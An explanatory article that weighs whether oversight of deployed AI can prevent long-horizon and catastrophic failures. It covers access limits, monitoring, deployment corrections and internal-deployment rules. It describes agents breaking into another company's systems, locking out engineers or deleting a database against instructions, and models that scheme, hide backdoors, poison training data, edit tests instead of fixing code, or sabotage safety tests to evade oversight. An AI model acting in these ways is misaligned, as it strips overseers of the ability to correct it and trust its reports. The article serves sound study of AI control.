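# Whether oversight of deployed AI can prevent long-horizon and catastrophic failures

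## What deployment oversight is and which failures it is meant to prevent

Deployment oversight is the set of rules and practices that govern the release and use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It includes tests before release, limits on who may use the system and what it may access, monitoring, incident reports, and the power to pause or withdraw the system. It does not include rules on whether a company may build a system or how it must train one. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call reliance on these tools nearly universal, and cite the European Union's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

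Oversight tools matter more now that many AI systems are agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines an agent as a system that can plan and act on its own towards a goal, using whatever tools it has. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with access to a company's email and bank account may act on a bad decision before anyone reviews it.

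### The path from training to general release

A company trains a model by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on large amounts of text and many practice tasks. The company's own staff then start using the model, often well before any customer sees it. This stage is called internal deployment. The company may then release the model to chosen partners, and later to anyone who pays.

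Anthropic, a US developer, followed this path with its Mythos models in the first half of 2026. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests and risks, includes an alignment assessment done before internal deployment. Such an assessment looks for misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. The assessment took 24 hours, and staff got an early version of the model on 24 February. Anthropic then gathered reports from pilot users and used automated monitoring to check records of the model's work. Outside testers also examined the model.

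Anthropic released the model only to organisations that would use it for defence, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

A successor reached general release on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards on, while a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort incoming requests) screen for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Help Net Security reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal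 jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards.

That result is real, but it concerns what customers might do with the model. It is little evidence of what the model might do by itself in the middle of a long job. The alignment assessment and the monitoring of staff use are the relevant tools for that, and both began months before the public launch.

The table sets out the main tools. Manheim and Homewood list most of the needs and weaknesses in it.

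| Tool | Place on the path | Who operates it | What it needs | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Before internal use and before each release | Developer's safety staff, outside evaluators, government institutes | Expertise, time before the launch date, a precise description of the risk | Testers miss what nobody foresaw, or test what is easy to test |
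| Access limits | From internal use onwards | Developer; customers, for their own agents | A full account of what the system can reach | Gaps in the rules, deliberate bypass |
| Monitoring | Whenever the model runs | Developer; customers, for their own agents | Complete logs, a clear definition of failure, people with attention to spare | Alert fatigue, late detection |
| Incident reports | After a failure or near miss | Developer or customer reports; regulator or industry body collects | Protection for staff who speak up, an honest safety culture | Firms hide failures or do not look hard for them |
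| Rollback and withdrawal | After a sign of trouble | Developer, sometimes on a regulator's order | An earlier version that works, authority to act fast, sole possession of the weights | The harm is already permanent |

Access limits can restrict where a system is used and what it can do, as well as who can use it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates three things that a deployer can restrict: the deployment context (the job and its setting), the affordances (the resources through which a system can affect the world) and the permissions (what it has authority to do with them). For an agent that answers a clinic's email, the mail server is an affordance, and sending without a human's approval is a permission. If the clinic removes that permission, the agent can still draft replies, but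 a bad draft does no harm unless someone approves it. Stix and colleagues recommend these restrictions partly because researchers do not agree on which abilities, or what level of them, would let a system escape control, and a deployer can apply the restrictions without settling that question.

A developer can withdraw a model only while it holds every copy. Manheim and Homewood note that once a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it generally has no oversight of what others do with them. Users can also train the safeguards away.

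People outside the companies also have little information. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel also calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" and says most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

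In a passage of the Mythos Preview system card that *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces, Anthropic warned that more capable models often choose methods that an average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. Such models also do well with more freedom, so users may watch them less even as their work becomes harder to follow.

### Control and oversight

People use "oversight" loosely, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish it from "control". Control, in their usage, means operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent a failure, such as a sandbox that seals an agent off from the internet, a hard limit on spending, or a shutdown procedure. Oversight, in their narrower sense, is either a governance function or a response after the fact. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. In everyday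 use, "deployment oversight" covers both control and this narrower kind of oversight.

Their main point is that oversight prevents a failure only when it can trigger a control. Suppose a red team discovers that an agent will give passwords to anyone who asks. That discovery prevents leaks only if someone acts on it by retraining the agent, removing its access to passwords, or delaying the launch. Similarly, an alarm prevents nothing if nobody on duty has the authority to stop the system.

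Liability and incident reports take effect after the damage is done, making the next failure less likely by punishing those responsible or informing others. This is valuable where failures are frequent and survivable. For example, a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment and learn from it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that such after-the-fact methods are not enough to prevent loss of control. The reason seems clear, since these methods only help if people can recover from the first failure.

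Controls also have limits. An automatic control needs someone to define in advance what the system may and may not do, which is feasible for a fuel pump but much less so for a general-purpose agent in an unfamiliar setting. A human control needs a person who can understand and react before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood give the example of AI-written changes to complex software, where even the software's developers very often do not understand what a change will do. A person who approves such changes without understanding them has only nominal control.

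They also suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of how well a set of safeguards works. Suppose a company records 90% of what its agents do, its reviewers spot 80% of the failures in those records, and its staff fix 70% of the failures they spot. Although each rate is fairly high, only about half of all failures get fixed (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The measure counts all failures equally, so it suits frequent small errors better than a single disaster.

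Control and oversight are not always clearly distinct. An inspector at the end of a factory line oversees production if the system is the line alone, but is part of the control if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood accept this and ask only that operators state which arrangement they have and why it suffices for the risk. They are hopeful about limited, well-understood systems, but doubt that either control or oversight is a workable strategy for many proposed autonomous systems.

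### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Writers on AI use "long-horizon" for two different things, and the tools that suit one may be useless for the other.

One is the long-running task, on which an agent works alone for hours, days or weeks. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent on Friday evening to match a year of invoices to bank payments by Monday. On Saturday the agent misreads a supplier's currency and carries the error through several hundred entries. The whole failure happens within a weekend and is recorded in one log, so a reviewer who reads the log on Saturday night can stop it.

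The other is the slow failure, in which harm builds up over months or years from many steps, each acceptable on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This could happen even if the AI made no mistakes, and a perfect log of its actions might show nothing wrong, because the change was in the doctors. A hospital would have to test its doctors without the AI periodically and compare the results with an earlier baseline to notice the decline. This is one study, and Bengio and colleagues say that long-term evidence is scarce, so nobody yet knows whether the loss of skill is temporary or lasting.

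Millions of one-minute conversations could produce a slow failure, even without an agent or a long task. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge of it, and passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" is also defined inconsistently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted only cases with no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. The EU wording, read broadly, covers this case,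 but the report's definition does not, because people easily regained control.

A review of 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for their economic cost to be estimated. The review ranked these 12 by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the system and the harm it has set off), and used the ranking to define three degrees of loss of control.

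**Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, an office agent told to list cheap flights buys a ticket instead, and the firm cancels it that afternoon.

**Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. For example, an agent that balances load on a regional power grid could lock the engineers out and keep restoring itself from backup machines. The engineers might regain control of the grid after three weeks by disconnecting and replacing the servers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

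**Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, which in practice means human extinction. For example, an AI system that runs automated laboratories could release a series of engineered diseases that nobody survives.

The border between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event at $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They place each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 by the formula

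position = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where 5.5 × 10¹⁴ dollars, or $550 trillion, marks the top of the scale. Each tenfold rise in cost adds just under 7 points. The $1.4 billion border falls at 62, and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, at about 71. Eight scenarios count as bounded and four as strict. None was a deviation, and Stix and colleagues therefore leave deviation out of loss of control proper.

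The categories are useful, but the numbers behind them should be treated with some caution. Twelve scenarios is a small set, and people who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, so the lack of small ones is not surprising. A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, because there is so little literature on persistence, so the graph does not measure them separately. It cannot properly place a program that does little damage but that nobody can remove, or a very costly accident that ends in a minute. This matters for oversight because shutdown and withdrawal act on persistence.

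Stix and colleagues also call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to say when control was lost. Some deviations could be early signs of something worse, but most are probably mistakes, and an operator looking at one cannot easily tell which it is.

### How far experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about how likely these failures are. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction plausible, while others consider catastrophic loss of control implausible. They attribute this split to three disagreements.

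Experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever be capable of evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop them. They also disagree about propensity, meaning whether systems would tend to use such abilities against people's wishes. The usual worry is misalignment, which can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but its performance in training had not revealed this. Experts dispute whether such a mistake becomes more dangerous in a far more capable system. The third disagreement is about whether companies and governments, under commercial pressure to move quickly, will deploy such systems with access to power grids, financial systems or AI research itself.

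Some sceptics think AI will never develop the necessary abilities. Others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This second argument assumes that deployment oversight works, so it cannot be evidence that oversight works.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control in the severe sense they defined. By September there was new evidence. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present that summer, when agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. People stopped that incident, and it was far from a catastrophe. The panel's page on the full brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment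 and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

Whether oversight tools work depends on which tools are used, the degree of failure and the amount of warning, so a single probability would not settle the question. The warning window is the time from the first visible sign of a problem to the first irreversible failure. The response lag is the time from that same sign to a working countermeasure. A tool that waits for a sign can prevent the irreversible failure only if the response lag is shorter than the warning window. For example, the grid engineers might see the first odd command on Monday morning and be shut out by the agent that night. A team that needs two days to trace the command and get permission to disconnect the agent would then be too late, however good its monitoring. The same two days might be enough to deal with a deviation.

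## The view that oversight at the point of use can be enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for relying on oversight at the point of use. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but left people in charge. They expect AI to become far more capable but think people can still control it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Their argument excludes military AI.

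Their reasoning comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does harm when people put it to use, and the harm depends on where they use it and what they let it do.
2. Organisations adopt a technology much more slowly than inventors improve it, and most slowly where mistakes are costly.
3. The delay gives people time to find a system's faults in minor uses before they trust it with major ones.
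4. Operators can limit a system's power without knowing whether its aims are good.
5. Nobody can foresee every danger, so society gains more from being able to absorb and repair damage than from trying to predict it.

Conclusion: governments and companies should concentrate on the point of use, and need not restrict who may build powerful AI.

### Slow adoption and limited power

The claim about adoption rests on history. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and workforce around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but the difference between having access to a tool and reorganising work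 around it still matters. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies now release new abilities to everyone at once, which removes a buffer that earlier technologies had.

The safety argument is largely separate. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent very capable AI systems from gaining great power. Many people who worry about AI think such systems will inevitably gain it, so they put their hopes in alignment, which means giving the systems good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead use methods that engineers already apply to other machines. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when it crosses a set limit. Stock markets added new circuit breakers after a sudden crash in 2010 that automated trading was suspected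 of contributing to. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems monitor the more capable ones.

They do not want a person to approve every action. They think that in most settings that person would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. But they are confident about the other methods, and they write in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

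In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption of a technology by organisations does not prevent an attacker from doing harm with it. The same seems true of an agent that escapes its operators, which could break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital had decided to use AI. For escapes, then, the case for relying on oversight at the point of use depends almost entirely on limiting what agents can reach and on protecting everyone else's systems.

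They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. Even then, they expect outside limits to hold, since a system cannot lift a legal restriction or give itself a network connection by improving its own design.

### Deployment corrections

A developer also needs a way to act when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a set of responses based on how cybersecurity teams handle attacks. The responses range from blocking a single user to destroying the model.

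The mildest corrections apply to users. A developer can block people who misuse the model, or limit it to approved customers, such as emergency services. It can also cap requests per hour, which slows down a large disinformation campaign but hardly affects someone who asks a few questions a day.

Other corrections reduce what the model can do. The developer can filter out dangerous answers, limit how much text the model can consider at once, or stop it from setting new sub-goals. The developer can also ban high-stakes uses such as driving cars, or cut the model's connections to the web and to other software. As a last resort, the developer can take the model off the market, turn off the machines that run it, delete it, or keep it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

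Someone has to decide in advance what triggers each correction and who may order it. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report from the same group, lists such thresholds and continuous logging among the things that corrections depend on. Some triggers have to be automatic because a person would act too late. For example, blocking a user's account doesn't help once a model has sent that user the design of a new pathogen. Other triggers need human judgement. O'Brien and colleagues leave each developer to decide how widely to share the authority to order corrections, and give one example from Toyota, which let any worker on a production line stop it.

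One of their invented cases shows how the timing might work. A user asks a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the model hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of the answers customers receive have nothing to do with their questions, and this rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic rule closes the model to all but essential customers once 3% of answers draw complaints. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded there has been a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader has the authority to shut the model down and does so.

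The case is meant to show the system working, but it also shows a weakness. Only about a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who could complain, because the rest go to automated programs. If the rule counts complaints as a share of all answers, it takes effect only when 30% of answers are wrong (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03), perhaps two hours after the trouble began. The essential customers, who have the most to lose from a bad answer, keep using the faulty model until the full shutdown. The response lag is about four hours, which might be fine for a model that is only stealing computing time but far too long for one copying itself to other companies' machines.

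A model also becomes harder to shut down as more people depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, but neither had been available long enough for other businesses to build much on it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

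O'Brien and colleagues are much less sure about harms that build up gradually, and do not know whether these tools would work against them. Such harms may never look like an incident, so nothing would trigger a correction.

### Restricting an agent at a power company

Stix and colleagues' framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions applies before anything goes wrong. The danger of a context depends as much on the AI system's job as on its setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a much less dangerous context than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread quickly through connected systems. They count critical infrastructure, some military uses and AI research itself as high-stakes, and say operators should reject a few uses, such as direct control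 of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

For each affordance, the operator asks whether the job requires it and what else the system could do with it. The operator then grants only the permissions the system needs to finish the job, and reviews them regularly. The restrictions apply equally to a misaligned system and to what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, such as the bug that made early GPT models explain the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated string of letters.

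Suppose a power company uses an agent to maintain the software that balances supply and demand across its grid. At first the agent works directly on the live system. It has an administrator's password and open internet access, it can create cloud accounts, and it installs its own updates at night.

The company then changes all three elements. The agent now works only on a copy of the software that has no connection to the grid (context). It loses the administrator's password and the cloud accounts, and can download code only from an approved library inside the company (affordances). It may propose updates but not install them (permissions). An engineer reviews each proposal, and staff install approved updates in one district first, keeping the old version ready.

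| Failure | Before the restrictions | After the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cuts off a district by sending a wrong command | Possible | Impossible, because it has no connection to the grid |
| The agent deletes the live control database | Possible | Impossible, for the same reason |
| The agent copies itself or company data to an outside server | Possible | Possible only if it finds a hole in the barrier or gets a person's help |
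| The agent gives itself wider access | Possible | Possible only if it finds a hole or persuades an employee |
| A faulty update reaches the grid | Possible, everywhere at once | Possible if the engineer misses the fault, but in one district first |
| Many small updates use up the grid's safety margin over a year | Possible | Possible |
| Engineers forget how to maintain the software themselves | Possible | Possible |

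The improvement is large, and the company achieved it without solving any research problem. The direct failures are gone, and escapes are harder. How much harder depends on the quality of the barrier, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were being evaluated at the time. Stix and colleagues themselves warn that more advanced systems might get around such limits or persuade people to relax them.

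The slow failures in the last two rows have hardly changed. Each update that reduces the safety margin might save money and pass review, and no rule about the agent's access would stop it. The company would need a separate rule about the grid, such as a minimum reserve that no update may reduce, and would have to make its engineers do some maintenance by hand.

### Whether competition will undo the restrictions

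The restricted agent is also slower. A rival company that lets its agent install updates overnight without an engineer will save money, and the careful company's managers will feel pressure to do the same. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to widen agents' permissions over time, until society becomes vulnerable to loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to cut corners on safety are an old problem and that regulation is a known remedy. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all cut corners while other people suffered the consequences, and stopped when regulators made them bear those consequences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the more careful developers of self-driving cars did better. Waymo had a strong safety record and pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which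 was notorious for lax safety.

This reply is persuasive for the power company, because a blackout is obvious, the victims know whom to blame, and regulators already supervise the industry. But Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample themselves. Social media companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and neither customers nor regulators have done much to stop them, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular feed caused a particular harm. Most slow failures are also hard to trace to a cause. People who lose a skill or a safety margin over several years may never connect the loss to an AI system, so the company that caused it would face little pressure to change.

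Competition also discourages companies from withdrawing dangerous models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that does so may lose its customers to a competitor that does not. They recommend industry-wide agreements on when to act, along with regulation or financial incentives to make caution less costly.

### Learning from limited release

Supporters of iterative deployment argue that a developer should release a system to a few users in low-risk settings, fix the faults that appear, and widen its use as its record improves. They think real use exposes faults that no test would reveal.

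Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers had apparently not expected such long ones.

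There are general reasons to expect such surprises. O'Brien and colleagues note that some faults arise only when a model interacts with other systems or with people who want to abuse it. Users also find ways to make a model more capable after release, for instance by connecting it to new tools, so the system that causes trouble may differ from the one the developer tested.

This kind of learning, like incident reporting, works only if people can recover from the failure. Doctors could still recognise sepsis without Epic's tool, so a hospital could discover that the tool was useless and carry on, but people could not try again after a permanent loss of control.

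Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a system would have to prove reliable on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. A system might instead pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception, and further defences would remain if those checks failed.

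The paperclip example is convincing about clumsy systems but less so about deceptive ones, which would also behave well in small tasks. The record of good behaviour is also only a few months long, and part of it comes from a different model. Anthropic's staff began using the first Mythos model in February 2026, and a successor was on general sale in June. The use of self-driving cars, by comparison, expanded gradually over more than two decades.

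### Resilience and the cost of speculation

If some failures will get past every check, the remaining defence is resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor take cybersecurity as their model. When the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, released fixes faster and paid people to report security holes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The companies' measures helped whoever the attacker was, and most would help against an escaped agent too. At the power company, resilience might mean spare equipment and staff who can run the grid by hand.

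They prefer this to nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so restrictions gain little time, and a society that has relied on them alone will be badly exposed when they fail. But they admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended, and that the US government has been slow to fund and coordinate their protection. This concession is serious because an escaped agent would face the defences that exist at the time.

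Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the way fear of catastrophe directs effort. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero. Research might settle the question, as further measurements did for an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Meanwhile, they say AI may worsen discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, and that these dangers matter far more if AI is a normal technology. In their view, reliance on nonproliferation draws attention away from sturdier defences, and research on dangerous abilities has left people knowing remarkably little about how criminals actually use AI.

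The complaint is stronger against expensive measures that would be useful only in an extreme scenario than against most of the tools described here. When a power company takes away its agent's administrator password, that one step protects it against an ordinary bug, a criminal who hijacks the agent and a misaligned model. The events at Hugging Face also make it harder to treat misaligned agents as purely speculative, although they do not show how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support early warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures and research to reduce that uncertainty. They also recommend that governments be ready to change course if AI does not develop as the two expect.

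## The view that oversight must begin inside the developer

Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow adoption to give people time to find a system's faults before they trust it with important work. AI developers are an exception, because they adopt their own models almost immediately. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code.

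Some researchers therefore want oversight to start when a company's own staff begin to use a model. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) makes the fullest case for this. It argues that the strongest systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, so checks tied to public release come too late. Inside the company, these systems may have wider access and fewer safeguards than any customer's version. They will also help build their successors, so one model's fault could pass to the next.

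### Months of use before release

The first claim is well supported. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech model Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

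Much of this delay is useful. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers, notes that companies spend the time on safety tests, and that defenders can use an unreleased model to fix security holes before attackers get anything similar. But a test in the sixth month cannot prevent an accident in the second. A model can also harm outsiders before it is launched, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

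Some models may never reach the public. A company might earn more by using a system that can do the work of an AI researcher than by selling it, and selling it would give rivals the same help. Stix and colleagues thought companies might keep their best systems to themselves permanently. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but it gave security as the reason and put a successor on general sale within months.

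### Wider access and fewer safeguards

Kwon and Casper describe how an internal model can differ from the version that customers get. Companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. Some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. The model may also be able to read private code, change experimental code, start training runs and give orders to other AI systems.

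Stix and colleagues expect internal safeguards to be weaker because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company has less reason to worry about its reputation when customers don't see how the model behaves. They admit they had little evidence of what companies do. Their complaint that nobody governs internal use also needs updating, because Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment assessment of Mythos Preview before staff got access. The assessment was a modest check, but it came at the point they recommend.

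Thieves also have reason to steal a model before its release. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop the most capable attackers, including governments. If thieves took the weights, the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

### How a fault could pass to the next model

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out ways in which AI systems that do AI research could escape human control. The map applies when three conditions hold together:

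- The company uses the system for AI research.
- The system is capable enough to take over at least part of that research.
- The system is misaligned and tends to scheme, meaning that it takes covert actions towards aims its developer does not share.

Several companies say they already meet the first condition. The third is much less certain, and hard to check because a scheming system tries to look harmless. Apollo Research built the map from published scenarios and its own expertise, so it describes what could happen but not how likely it is.

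The central worry is that a misaligned system could pass its misalignment on. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an internal model could do this kind of damage by putting weaknesses into code, poisoning the data that trains its successors, or manipulating safety research.

Training software determines what a new model learns from and which behaviour earns a reward. An internal model that writes this software could hide a flaw in it, and the flaw would affect every model trained with that software until someone found it.

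Training data poses a similar danger. Companies use models to write training examples and to help design the programs that score a new model's answers during training. If such a program scores evasive answers slightly too high, the new model will learn to be evasive. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned examples could manipulate a model's output. It also cites a 2024 experiment that produced "sleeper agents", models that passed every safety test and misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared.

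Suppose a company asks model A to write 50,000 programming exercises with solutions to help train model B. When its program fails a test, model A sometimes edits the test instead of fixing the program. It does this in one solution out of 200, so model B learns from 250 bad examples. An engineer who would recognise the trick at once reads 100 solutions at random. The chance that none of them contains it is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the engineer reads 600, the chance falls to about 5%.

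Reading more examples therefore works against an ordinary bad habit, but less well against a scheming model, which could make every example look innocent. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which language models passed on traits through hidden signals in data, so a careful reader might find nothing wrong.

Model B may then take over model A's job and write the exercises for model C. The habit could fade, because model B also learns from plenty of other material. Tests might also reveal it, but the company may use model A to run them. If model A reports good results for a bad model, or spoils the research that would have exposed the problem, it disables the check on its own code and data. Sabotage of the tests is therefore the most worrying of the three routes.

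A system might also become a schemer gradually. Stix and colleagues imagine one given the broad task of improving AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down. It finishes sooner each time it quietly gets around one, which reinforces the behaviour until it routinely evades oversight.

Faster research would leave less time to catch any of this. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. They then suppose that AI researchers raise this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so a normal year's progress would take half a year. They call this a tripling of the rate, but it only doubles the speed of progress. Tripling the speed would mean a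 27-fold gain each year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

These numbers are assumptions, but if a company replaces its AI researcher with a newer model every few months, a six-month review will finish after the model under review has trained its replacement.

### Rules before the first internal use

Leading AI companies already publish safety policies for the models they release. Stix and colleagues want them to extend these policies to models they use internally. Before giving staff access to a model, a company would test whether the model could scheme or evade control. Certain results, which they call tripwires, would oblige the company to restrict the model, monitor it more closely, or not use it.

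An internal usage policy would specify who may use the model and for what. Security researchers might get full access and the sales team none. The company could also limit the share of critical code that the model writes on its own, and require a review before anyone runs that code. The policy would also cover use by other AI systems, since they may become the model's main users.

Under this plan, a technical team inside the company would run the tests and apply the restrictions, while a separate board would decide whether staff may use the model. The board could consist of outside experts or, once a model affects national security, government officials. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board has little force if others can dissolve or overrule it, and cite the fate of OpenAI's former board as a warning.

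Staff with access, and in serious cases a government agency, would receive a system card before internal use began. The agency could also receive a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in its intended job. Any event that undermined this argument would count as an incident and trigger an emergency plan that the company and the government had agreed on.

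Other dangerous industries already work this way. In the United States, a company needs a special certificate from the aviation regulator before it can test-fly a new aircraft. Kwon and Casper add that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their plans before they begin trials. These precedents justify early inspection, but they do not show that it would work as well for AI, because nobody has a test for scheming that is as reliable as an aviation inspector's check for a cracked wing.

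### What companies would disclose

Charnock and colleagues divide the information that outsiders need into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a company would report | What it would reveal | Main risk of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks, differences from public models, share of internal computing that goes to these models | How far internal models are ahead, and how fast the company is automating research | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up |
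| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, share of changes to training software that an expert reviews | How far an accident could spread before a person noticed, and whether a model can affect its successors | Rivals learn the company's methods |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, human approvals, attempts to defeat the safeguards, results of misalignment tests | Whether the safeguards suit the danger and hold up under attack | Attackers learn where the gaps are |
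| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report problems, planned responses | Whether the company has prepared for the worst cases, and who would act | The company avoids looking for problems it would have to report |

If companies will not report everything, Charnock and colleagues would have them start with four items: the worrying behaviour they watch for and how they plan to respond, the gap between their internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training software that a human expert reviews.

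The last item is the most useful for judging whether a fault could pass between models. Suppose a company makes 1,000 such changes a month and experts review 80% of them. A year later it makes 2,000 a month and experts review 20%. The number of unreviewed changes has risen from 200 to 1,600 a month, and a regulator could see this without reading any code.

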